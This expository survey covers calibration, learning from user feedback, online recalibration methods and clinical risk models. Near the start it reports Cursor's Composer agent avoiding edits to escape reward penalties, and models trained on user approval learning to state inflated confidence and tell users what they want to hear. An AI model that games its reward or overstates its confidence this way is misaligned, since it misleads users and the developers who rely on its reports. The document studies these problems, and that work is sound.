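Jackson and colleagues contrast Tab, which gives no score for its suggestions, with GitHub Copilot, another coding assistant. In 2022, Copilot used a separate small model to score each suggestion and hid those scoring below 15%. Jackson and colleagues guess that the score predicted acceptance. If so, a developer could check its calibration by comparing it with actual acceptance rates.

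Jackson and colleagues report that Cursor's coding agent, Composer, learned to avoid bad reactions by asking clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not be penalised for code it had not written. Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward.

The company argues that real users are harder to fool than a benchmark because they are trying to get something done. This is plausible for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so the feedback won't reflect a bug that first appears a month later.

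### A year of nightly training

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when a small model trains every night on its own work. Most of the experiments used a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

1. During the day, the model attempts 30 shopping tasks, and a simulated user reacts to each attempt.
2. A judge decides which attempts become lessons.
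3. At night, training adjusts a small set of added weights on the new lessons and some recent ones. The original weights stay frozen.
4. On most mornings, the model takes an exam of 50 separate tasks, which gives a score from 0 to 100 for how well its purchases match the requests.

Kongsilp ran this loop 127 times across two benchmarks, for up to a year per run, and varied the judge. The first comparison lasted 14 days and had five runs per judge, though one of the self-judging runs crashed.

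| Judge | Basis for accepting an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score | 63 |
| Stated verdict | Simulated user's verdict, read without error | 42 |
| Self | Model's review of its attempt | 27 |
| Self, hearing the user | The same review plus the user's words | 23 |
| None | No training | 14 |

When models were judged by the true outcome, scores rose from 13 to about 62 within a week and stayed there. The models that judged themselves reached 55 by day 7 but lost half of that in the following week. Kongsilp ran the version that also used the user's reactions for a full year, with five new runs. Its average score peaked at 52 around day 6, returned to its starting level of 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. The one year-long run judged by the true outcome finished at 61. Three alternative designs for the added weights did not stop the decline.

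The comparison is slightly imperfect because runs with the other judges included retries of failed attempts and training on those retries, while runs with the true outcome as judge did not. With the true outcome as judge, the share of exam tasks in which the model bought something rose from 19% to 99%, but the average quality of its purchases did not improve. In this shop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase, and in the runs that collapsed it had stopped buying.

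### Polite failures

Kongsilp also built a separate frozen model to read users' reactions, so that the learner could not influence how its work was judged. The first version of this reader did fairly well with simulated users who reacted plainly. Kongsilp then made the users more realistic, and some of them politely thanked the learner for trying and then gave up. The second version of the reader mistook some of these thanks for approval. In three of the five runs with that version, the learner trained on one to three of these misread failures on the first night, fell to scores of 0 to 3 and never recovered.

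The third version ignores any reaction that is not a clear verdict on the result. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, but between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of their lessons were failures. They received about two lessons a day, compared with about 20 for the true-outcome judge, though Kongsilp could not determine whether this caused the decline.

The final experiment used τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where customers can't see whether the agent has made the right changes in the company's database. The third reader interpreted the customers correctly, but in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it anyway. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that a 1.7-billion-parameter model completed fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered the score, to 13%, perhaps because most of those lessons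 came from airline tasks. The experiment had no untrained run for comparison.

Before any training, the reader found approval after 6% of successful airline conversations and 30% of failed ones, so $s - f$ is negative and more approval would indicate worse performance. A more accurate reader could not fix this, because the customers did not know the outcome.

Across 97 of the two-week WebShop runs, the share of failures among a run's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Excluding the true-outcome runs, the correlation was −0.61. The correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces mostly failures, which raises their share among its lessons. The first night gives better evidence, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, seven trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven had final scores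 of 3 or below. Of the other 13, only one had a final score below 28, and it never accepted a lesson.

Kongsilp measured task success but not calibration, so the experiments do not show whether the models became overconfident as their performance declined. The users were all simulated. The models were also very small, and larger ones may judge their own work better.

### Learning from what users write

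A written complaint carries more information than a thumbs-down because the user can explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used two large collections of real conversations to test whether this extra information helps. They had GPT-4o-mini write new answers to users' prompts and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models, Vicuna and Mistral, on the results. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder ones. These are the scores after training on prompts from one collection, WildChat.

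| Training answers | MT-Bench: Vicuna | MT-Bench: Mistral | WildBench: Vicuna | WildBench: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Prompts that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints improved results on the short questions but worsened them on the hard ones from WildBench. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench's requests are already precise, so a model that has learned to guess what users want but haven't said may follow those requests less closely.

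Praise was also unreliable. The prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and some users praised the model for complying with requests it should have refused. The approval rate for bad answers therefore varies with the request, so a single value of $f$ cannot correct for this variation.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that the usual evaluation fails to show its value. They planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them, with and without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86% to 96% for a large model and from 43% to 78% for a small one. On real conversations, the large model resolved 89% of users' complaints with feedback and 70% without it.

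They then took the real cases in which the large model had resolved the complaint only with feedback, and a language model acting as judge preferred the corrected answer in 34% of them. Since Liu and colleagues also relied on model judges, some of their negative results may reflect the judges' errors. But the feedback is guaranteed to be right only for the planted errors. In the real conversations, "resolved" means that the new answer did what the user asked, which is a poor test when the user is mistaken. Human checks of these real cases also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts.

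A newer method does report gains from real conversations. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, compare the probability of each token in an answer before and after the model sees the user's next message:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

Here $x$ is the conversation so far, $y_i$ is the $i$-th token of the answer, $y_{<i}$ are the tokens before it, and $o$ is the user's next message. Training makes $y_i$ more probable if $A_i$ is positive and less probable if $A_i$ is negative. If a user writes "I said YES or NO only", the extra words in the previous answer become less probable. An unrelated message changes the probabilities very little, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

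After training on 14,000 conversations chosen for their feedback, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved on all five tests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, rose from 62.5% to 63.3%. Training on a random sample of conversations produced smaller gains and lowered the score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts by 0.6 points. A 4-billion-parameter model lost 1.2 points on those prompts even when trained on the selected conversations.

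None of these tests measured calibration. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, in an idealised model of user behaviour, the method maximises the user's hidden reward, so it too learns what users want to hear. With simulated users, it learned this well enough to beat the original model in over 85% of comparisons after only 50 exchanges. The researchers warn that the method cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from attempts to manipulate the model.

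Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, limit what each user message can change. A frozen model divides the message into requirements of the original task, optional preferences, and content to ignore. The requirements change the trained model's default behaviour, while a second set of added weights learns when the preferences apply. This should stop one user's preferences from becoming the default for everyone. The method protects against a mistaken correction only if the frozen model detects the mistake.

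### Rewarding stated confidence

Even a perfect answer key does not make a model's stated confidence accurate. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is the same whether the model states a confidence of 10% or 100%, so training does not favor the accurate figure. A wrong guess also earns no less than an admission of ignorance.

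Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract a Brier penalty. With $y = 1$ for a correct answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = y - (q-y)^2.$$

If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p) = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the best report is $q = p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ increases with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

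The second property depends on the scoring rule. A Brier penalty alone would give a perfect score to a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%. Adding a logarithmic penalty to the correctness reward has a similar flaw. An honest answer with a 50% chance of being right scores $0.5 - \ln 2$, or about −0.19, on average, while a deliberately wrong one with 0% confidence scores 0. Honest answers score higher on average only if their chance of being right is above about 65%. A larger reward for correctness lowers this threshold, but never to zero.

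The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of these paragraphs so that the model would often be uncertain. They also tested the model on six other datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
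| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model appears to have claimed near certainty in every answer, since its ECE equals its error rate and its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier penalty almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy, and it reduced the ECE on mathematics problems from 0.26 to 0.10. The improvement carried over only partly to other datasets, where the ECE was still large, at 0.21.

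The penalty calibrates the model's stated confidence, $q$, to whatever $y$ records. If $y$ is a user's approval, the model in the opening example learns to state 60%, though it is right half the time. A developer who knows how often users approve correct answers ($s$) and wrong answers ($f$) can correct this. Because $y$ is 0 or 1, the reward simplifies to $2qy - q^2$. Replacing $y$ in this formula with $(y-f)/(s-f)$ gives an expected reward of $2qc - q^2$, which is highest when $q$ equals the true accuracy, $c$. With $s$ at 90% and $f$ at 30%, each approval counts as about 1.17 and each rejection as −0.5. If $f$ later rises to 60% and the developer keeps using 30%, a model that is right half the time learns to state 75%.

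Users may also approve of an answer partly because it sounds confident. Suppose each extra 10 points of stated confidence raise the chance of approval by one point. With approval as $y$, the model then maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence equal to the resulting approval rate divided by 0.9. If users approve of 60% of its answers, the best confidence to state is 67%, which is higher than even the approval rate.

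## Recalibrating online without trusting the model

Estimating accuracy from users' approval requires knowing how often they approve of wrong answers, and that rate can change as the model trains. Some methods need no assumptions about such rates. They record forecasts and outcomes and adjust each new forecast or interval to offset past errors. Their guarantees hold for every sequence of outcomes, and some hold even if the outcomes depend on the forecasts, but the methods need a record of what really happened.

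### Why a fixed rule can always fail

Dawid doubted that any prior would keep a Bayesian forecaster calibrated whatever happened, but he did not rule it out. Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior can. Suppose that after a forecast of $x$ the event has probability $f(x)$, where $f(x)$ never equals $x$. Then every forecast that the forecaster keeps using is miscalibrated. For example, if $f(x)$ is $x + \tfrac12$ for forecasts up to one half and $1-x$ above that, a forecast of 30% leads to a frequency of 80%, and a forecast of 70% leads to 30%.

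The argument requires only that the past determine the forecast, so it applies to any rule without randomness, Bayesian or not. Keeping the forecast secret does not help, because anyone who knows the rule and the past can work it out. The function must jump somewhere, since every continuous function from $[0,1]$ to itself has a point where $f(x) = x$.

### How randomising helps

Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster that randomises can bring its forecasts as close as it likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and everything that has happened so far chooses each outcome, as long as the opponent doesn't know the forecaster's current random draw.

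Foster's *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (1999) gives a simple procedure that randomises only between two very close forecasts. A version of the argument shows why this is enough. Let the forecaster use a grid of probabilities with spacing $\delta$, and let $G(p)$ be the surplus at $p$, meaning the number of times the event has happened after a forecast of $p$ minus the number expected. The surplus can't be negative at 0% or positive at 100%, so somewhere on the grid there are two neighbours, $p$ and $p+\delta$, with $G(p) \ge 0$ and $G(p+\delta) \le 0$. The forecaster announces $p$ with probability $w$ and $p+\delta$ otherwise, choosing $w$ so that

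$$w\,G(p) + (1-w)\,G(p+\delta) = 0.$$

If the outcome is $y$ after a forecast of $p$, the squared surplus at $p$ changes by $2G(p)(y-p) + (y-p)^2$. Averaged over the draw, the first part of the change is

$$2w\,G(p)(y-p) + 2(1-w)\,G(p+\delta)(y-p-\delta) = 2w\,G(p)\,\delta.$$

This part no longer contains the outcome $y$, so the opponent's choice doesn't affect it. The second part adds at most 1 per round. A fine enough grid and enough rounds make the average calibration error arbitrarily small.

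For example, suppose the surplus is 6 at a forecast of 49% and −3 at 50%, and the forecaster picks 49% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3. The first part of the change then averages 0.04, whether or not the event happens. If the opponent sees which forecast was drawn, it makes the event happen after 49% and prevents it after 50%. The surplus at the drawn forecast then always moves further from zero, and the first part of the change averages 4.04.

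### When people can read the forecast

A published forecast can put the opponent in this second position. A traffic app can randomise between two forecasts, but drivers choose their routes after seeing the one it announces. Foster and Vohra's condition holds if the forecast stays secret until the outcome is settled, or if the outcome doesn't respond to the forecast, as with the weather.

Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, call forecasts that people see before they act "leaky". They prove that even when forecasts are leaky, a rule without any randomness can guarantee a weaker kind of calibration, called smooth calibration, against every opponent, using only a fixed number of recent rounds. Ordinary calibration evaluates forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% separately, whereas smooth calibration combines nearby forecasts. Suppose it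 rains on 10 of 200 days with a forecast of 30.01% and on 80 of 100 days with a forecast of 29.99%. Each forecast is badly wrong on its own, but it rains on 90 of the 300 days, which is 30%.

However, smooth calibration can be nearly worthless. Suppose an event happens exactly when its forecast is below 50%, and a forecaster alternates between 49.99% and 50.01%. The forecaster is smoothly calibrated because the event happens half the time, even though anyone could predict every outcome by checking whether the forecast is below 50%.

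The guarantee is more useful if people respond gradually to the forecast. Foster and Hart show that when the outcome is a fixed, continuous function of the forecast, most forecasts must be close to points where the two agree. In the earlier loop where the outcome rate was $1.1 - 1.2p$, retraining on the latest data eventually made the forecast swing between 0% and 100%. A smoothly calibrated forecaster would stay close to 50%, where the forecast matches the outcome rate, most of the time. If several forecasts are self-consistent, as in the bank run example, the guarantee doesn't determine which one the forecaster finds.

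Gupta and Ramdas (2022), in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, let the forecaster announce a short interval of probabilities instead of a single number.

### How fast the error can shrink

The usual measure of total error over $T$ rounds is $\sum_p |G(p)|$. Dividing it by $T$ gives the ECE with a separate bin for each forecast value. Foster and Vohra's method keeps the expected total to at most a constant times $T^{2/3}$. Nobody improved on that exponent for more than two decades, until Dagan, Golowich and colleagues (2024) lowered it by an unspecified amount in *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration*. They also proved that an opponent can force an error of order $T^{0.54389}$ even if it chooses outcomes without seeing any forecasts.

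Dagan and colleagues' proof turns calibration into a game on a row of cells. In each round, one player points at an empty cell and the other puts a plus or a minus there. The second player may also erase any minuses to the left of that cell and any pluses to its right. Roughly, the cells stand for ranges of probability, and the signs stand for the direction of the forecaster's accumulated error. Erasing a sign corresponds to a chance to cancel past errors. They show that if the second player can always keep the number of surviving signs low enough, a forecaster can beat the old rate.

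*Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) builds on this with a computationally efficient method, which the original argument did not provide. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) also builds on it, giving the first explicit exponent below two thirds, about 0.66294.

*A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (Ji and Gu, 2026) settled the rate for smooth calibration in November at order $\sqrt T$. Fair coin tosses are too easy a test, because a forecaster can offset past errors by moving slightly away from 50%. Ji and Gu instead use an opponent that raises the event's probability above one half when the event has happened more often than forecast. The forecaster can then reduce the accumulated error only by forecasting a probability higher than that, which is a detectable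 error at high forecasts. If the accumulated error reaches $\sqrt T/3$ anyway, the opponent repeats one outcome until the end so that the error can never shrink.

The table compares the rates over a million rounds, ignoring the constants in front of them.

| Bound | Total error | Average error per forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra's method | $T^{2/3}$ | 1.00 points |
| Best explicit exponent | $T^{0.66294}$ | 0.95 points |
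| Known minimum for ordinary calibration | $T^{0.54389}$ | 0.18 points |
| Smooth calibration | $T^{1/2}$ | 0.10 points |

The recent improvement therefore matters more for theory than for practice. Ji and Gu describe an earlier result that may be more useful to developers, an explicit deterministic rule whose forecasts are always within a total distance of $2\sqrt T + 1$ of a perfectly calibrated sequence. Over a million rounds, this is an average of 0.2 percentage points per forecast, and the bound holds even if people see the forecasts.

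### Adaptive conformal inference

A much simpler method works for intervals and sets. Ordinary conformal prediction uses past errors to choose the size of an interval, and it assumes that new cases are exchangeable with old ones. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) drops that assumption and adjusts the interval after each outcome.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of outcomes that the intervals should miss, for example 0.1. The method keeps a working value $\alpha_t$, which starts at some $\alpha_1$ between 0 and 1. In round $t$:

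1. It finds the size that would have covered a share $1-\alpha_t$ of recent errors and builds the interval from that. If $\alpha_t$ is below 0, the interval contains every possible answer. If $\alpha_t$ is above 1, it is empty.
2. It observes the outcome and sets $\mathrm{err}_t = 1$ if the interval missed it and $\mathrm{err}_t = 0$ otherwise.
3. It updates the working value with a fixed step size $\gamma$:

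$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.009, which widens the next interval, other things being equal. A success raises it by 0.001, so nine successes cancel one miss, which is the intended ratio.

The proof takes two steps. First, $\alpha_t$ can never leave the range from $-\gamma$ to $1+\gamma$. Each step is smaller than $\gamma$, and once $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the interval can't miss, so $\alpha_t$ has to rise. Once it exceeds 1, the empty interval always misses, so $\alpha_t$ has to fall. Second, adding up all the updates gives

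$$\alpha_{T+1} - \alpha_1 = \gamma \sum_{t=1}^{T} (\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

The left side is bounded, so the average on the right must approach zero:

$$\left|\frac1T \sum_{t=1}^T \mathrm{err}_t - \alpha\right| \le \frac{\max(\alpha_1,\, 1-\alpha_1) + \gamma}{T\gamma}.$$

With $\alpha_1 = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.01$ and 10,000 rounds, the bound is $0.91/100$, or about 0.009. Because $\alpha_t$ starts only 0.11 above its lowest possible value, the miss rate can be at most 0.11 percentage points above its target, though it can be up to 0.91 points below. Coverage over the 10,000 rounds is therefore between 89.89% and 90.91%. After 1,000 rounds, the limits are 88.9% and 99.1%.

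The proof uses arithmetic on a sequence of hits and misses. It holds with certainty for any model and any source of outcomes, even if people see the interval and react to it.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on stock-market volatility with a 90% coverage target, a step size of 0.005 and a forecasting model refitted to about five years of past data. They measured coverage over two-year windows. On the four stocks they highlight, coverage with a fixed $\alpha$ strayed far from 90%, for example for the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Coverage with the adaptive method stayed within the range that chance alone would produce. They chose these four stocks from twelve because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but the adaptive method did well on all twelve.

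### What average coverage leaves out

The guarantee can hold even when none of the intervals is useful. Suppose an opponent sees each interval and picks an outcome outside it whenever it can. With the settings above, 12 misses in a row push $\alpha_t$ from 0.1 to −0.008. The next eight intervals then contain every possible outcome, which brings $\alpha_t$ back to 0. From then on, each miss is followed by nine intervals that contain every possible outcome. Coverage settles at exactly 90%, even though every interval that rules anything out misses.

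Real users are rarely so hostile, but the example shows that the bound does not limit the size of the intervals. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (Barber and Tibshirani, 2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one because it applies only to average coverage over the stream. As with ordinary conformal prediction, coverage can be too high for easy cases and too low for hard ones. It can also vary over time, so a navigation app's intervals could miss ten journeys in a row during a storm and make up for them later. However, Gibbs and Candès prove that coverage is approximately right at most times if conditions change slowly and the forecasting method has a certain simple form.

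A larger step size $\gamma$ tightens the bound and helps the method respond to sudden changes, but it also makes the intervals alternate between too wide and too narrow.

Adaptive conformal inference also needs a new outcome for every update, to determine whether the interval missed. Calibration replay can work from a fixed store of labelled examples, and entropy matching needs labels only once. If a lender rejects an applicant, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is unknown. Skipping the update preserves the guarantee for the loans the lender made but gives none for the rejected applicants. If software records users' approval in place of the correct answer, the sets will have the right coverage for approval, but not necessarily for correctness.

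### Calibrating any forecaster on any stream

*Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasts for Arbitrary Sequences* (Marx, Kuleshov and Ermon, 2024) extends such guarantees from intervals to whole probability distributions. Its guarantees hold even if the opponent chooses the outcome after seeing the forecast.

Their method represents the calibration errors in each round as a list of numbers, $\pi_t$. For rain forecasts, there might be one entry for forecasts near 10%, one for forecasts near 20%, and so on. Let $S_t$ be the sum of these lists so far. Before each round, the forecaster looks for a forecast whose error will not point in the same direction as the accumulated error, whatever happens:

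$$\langle S_{t-1},\, \pi_t\rangle \le 0 \quad\text{for every possible outcome.}$$

The squared length of the sum is then

$$\|S_t\|^2 = \|S_{t-1}\|^2 + 2\langle S_{t-1}, \pi_t\rangle + \|\pi_t\|^2 \le \|S_{t-1}\|^2 + B,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible value of $\|\pi_t\|^2$. After $T$ rounds, $\|S_T\|^2$ is at most $BT$, so the average error has length at most $\sqrt{B/T}$. With $B = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, that is 0.01.

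A suitable forecast always exists if the errors are bounded, average zero when the outcome follows the forecast, and change continuously with the forecast. The continuity condition explains why this doesn't contradict Oakes's result. Ordinary ECE violates that condition because a tiny change can move a forecast into another bin. Marx and colleagues suggest counting a forecast near a boundary partly in each of the adjacent bins.

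A forecaster can be calibrated while ignoring information that a good model uses, as the constant rain forecast shows. Suppose a model forecasts a 90% chance of rain on half of days and 10% on the others, but it actually rains on 70% and 30% of those days, respectively. The model's Brier score is 0.25, of which 0.04 comes from miscalibration and 0.21 from the uncertainty that remains within each group of days. A forecaster who announces 50% every day is calibrated and also scores 0.25. Replacing the model's 90% forecasts with 70% and its 10% forecasts with 30% would reduce its score to 0.21.

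In *Proper Calibeating* (2026), Foster and Hart study methods for this second kind of correction, which they call "calibeating". The simplest is to forecast the average outcome from past occasions when the original model gave the same forecast. On any sequence, the resulting Brier score ends up no worse than the original model's score minus the part due to miscalibration. Foster and Hart show that some calibeating methods lose this advantage under a different proper scoring rule, but averaging keeps it under every proper rule that changes smoothly enough with the forecast.

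Marx and colleagues preserve a model's knowledge by adding the corrected forecasts' excess loss relative to that model to the list of errors. In the long run, the corrected forecasts then score about as well as the best of several existing models. In a feedback loop, though, this comparison uses the outcomes that followed the corrected forecasts. If the hospital had used the original model, it might have treated different patients and seen different outcomes, so matching that model's score doesn't show that switching to the corrected forecasts was harmless.

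Finding a suitable forecast can take too much computation, so the researchers built an approximate search called ORCA. It has no guarantee, but before each outcome it computes an approximate limit on how much worse the calibration could get. They tested it with four forecasting models on hourly wind power in Texas and monthly sunspot counts, for 1,000 rounds each. They measured the quantile calibration error, which is the sum of the squared gaps between the stated and observed frequencies for 99 quantiles. They compared ORCA with isotonic recalibration, which refits a rising curve from stated to observed frequencies on all past data.

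| Model | Wind: original | Wind: isotonic | Wind: ORCA | Sunspots: original | Sunspots: isotonic | Sunspots: ORCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient trees | 0.163 | 0.246 | 0.013 | 0.100 | 0.242 | 0.045 |
| Neural network | 0.142 | 0.121 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.147 | 0.042 |
| Hoeffding tree | 0.212 | 0.186 | 0.016 | 0.072 | 0.116 | 0.040 |
| Past outcomes only | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.084 | 0.040 |

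ORCA improved calibration in all eight cases, while isotonic recalibration made it worse in five. For gradient trees on wind power, the typical gap fell from about 4 percentage points to 1. The percentage error of ORCA's average forecast rose by 11% to 12% in two cases, fell substantially in two and changed less in the others. Wind and sunspots don't respond to forecasts, but the researchers also simulated an opponent that chose each outcome to maximise the calibration error, and ORCA again did better than the alternatives.

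### Bayesian recalibration of clinical models

Medicine has an established, simpler correction called logistic recalibration. If the original model gives a risk of $p$, the corrected risk $p'$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p'}{1-p'} = a + b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The number $a$ raises or lowers all the risks, and $b$ makes them more or less extreme. With $a=0$ and $b=1$, the risks don't change. Refitting $a$ and $b$ to each small batch of patients can make the model worse, because the fit picks up random variation. In *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2021) address this problem with online Bayesian updating and look for methods with performance guarantees.

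One such guarantee follows directly from Bayes' theorem. Suppose the learner puts a prior on pairs $(a,b)$, updates it after each patient and forecasts with the average over its posterior. The probability it gives to the whole record is at least the prior probability of any one pair $h$ times the probability that $h$ gives to the record. Taking logarithms,

$$\text{total loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{total loss of } h + \ln\frac{1}{P(h)},$$

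where the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. If the learner gives "no change" a prior probability of one half, its total loss can never exceed the original model's by more than $\ln 2$, or 0.69. Spread over 10,000 patients, this is 0.00007 each. The bound holds for any sequence, even if every pair $(a,b)$ is wrong, so here a Bayesian method has a guarantee that doesn't depend on its model. It limits the harm from updating, but it doesn't guarantee calibration, because no pair may fit well.

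Logistic recalibration worked well for hospital patients with Covid-19. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes models of 28-day survival whose calibration worsened during the pandemic. After every 500 new patients, software checked the latest 2,000 and updated the model if the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded 0.03. Every updating method tested reduced that gap by about 0.10 compared with the original model, and all had similar AUROCs. Adjusting $a$ alone worked almost as well as adjusting both numbers.

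Adjusting $a$ can correct for a shift in the overall death rate. But if doctors had used the forecasts to choose treatments, recalibration would have fitted the model to the results of those choices, as in the radiotherapy example.

### When recalibration makes calibration less steady

Frequent recalibration can improve average calibration while making it less predictable. Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, simulated deployment using records of 1.35 million loans. They trained a model on loans issued before 2010 to predict default, then tested several update policies on each year from 2010 to 2018. They measured volatility by adding the absolute yearly changes in AUROC and ECE and averaging the sums.

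| Policy | Average ECE | Average AUROC | Volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.0350 | 0.608 | 0.0321 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.0259 | 0.608 | 0.0422 |
| Retrain every year | 0.0246 | 0.661 | 0.0309 |
| Update only after large changes | 0.0319 | 0.641 | 0.0286 |

Yearly recalibration cut the average ECE by about a quarter but raised volatility by almost a third. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each new isotonic fit was too sensitive to the previous year's data.

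The evidence for a real difference in volatility is weak. The data cover only nine years, and the 95% interval without updates (0.033 to 0.078) overlaps widely with the one for yearly recalibration (0.036 to 0.118). The first interval doesn't contain the measured value of 0.0321, probably because the researchers resampled individual years, which placed distant years side by side. The selective policy retrained once and recalibrated twice, but they chose its thresholds using the same nine years, which makes its result look better than it should. A variant with one fewer recalibration had higher volatility (0.0349) but a much better average ECE (0.0263), so choosing a policy only for stability can lead to worse calibration.

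A lag alone can produce the same pattern. Suppose a model always forecasts a default rate of 20%, while the true rate alternates between 18% and 22%. The forecast is off by 2 points every year. If the lender resets the forecast each year to the previous year's rate, the error becomes 4 points. If the true rate rises by one point a year, the fixed forecast gets steadily worse, while the yearly reset keeps the error at one point. Real lenders face a longer lag, because a loan issued last year may not have had time to default.

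If the forecast also affects the outcome, resetting it each year to the latest default rate is the same as retraining in the one-equation loop, so the forecast can oscillate. Recalibrating on the average of all past years would prevent this, but that average would respond too slowly if default rates were changing for some other reason.

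## Measuring calibration inside a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, the measured error of a model's forecasts depends on which outcomes they are compared with. A hospital could compare forecasts with what happened after doctors saw them, what would have happened if nobody had seen them, or whatever its database recorded.

### One forecast, three errors

Suppose a model predicts that each of 1,000 patients has a 30% risk of an unplanned return to hospital within 30 days, and this is their true risk under ordinary care. Doctors see the forecasts and book early follow-up appointments for 600 of the patients, whose risk falls to 20%. As a result, 240 patients return instead of 300. A quarter of those 240 go to a different hospital, so the first hospital's database shows only 180 returns.

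| Outcomes used | Returns | Rate | Error of the 30% forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody had seen the forecasts | 300 | 30% | none |
| After doctors saw the forecasts | 240 | 24% | 6 points too high |
| In the hospital's database | 180 | 18% | 12 points too high |

Someone planning how many beds to keep free needs the 24%, but a doctor choosing whom to follow up needs the 30%. If successful follow-up lowered the doctor's forecast, the appointments would look unnecessary. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) therefore compares forecasts with the outcomes patients would have had under a reference treatment.

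Retraining a model until its forecasts match the outcomes seen in deployment does not help the doctor who uses them. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat in proportion to the forecast, retraining can settle on 30%. The patient then gets a milder treatment and has a 30% risk, so the forecast is calibrated, but a forecast of 50% would have led to better care.

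"No forecast" is also different from "no treatment", since doctors without a model still treat some patients. To measure calibration for untreated risk, *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) estimates how long treated patients would have survived without treatment and compares the forecasts with these estimated times. The result depends on a correct estimate of the treatment's effect.

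Developers increasingly use a language model to grade another model's answers, and these grades can be seriously wrong. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of a paediatric system in which such graders passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. A model could be perfectly calibrated to those grades and still be confident in unsafe answers.

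### Withholding forecasts from a random group

A hospital can learn what happens without forecasts by withholding them for some patients at random. Its software must still compute and store the withheld forecasts so that the hospital can measure their calibration. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a similar arrangement at Penda, a primary-care provider, where an AI tool ran silently for clinicians in the comparison group and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

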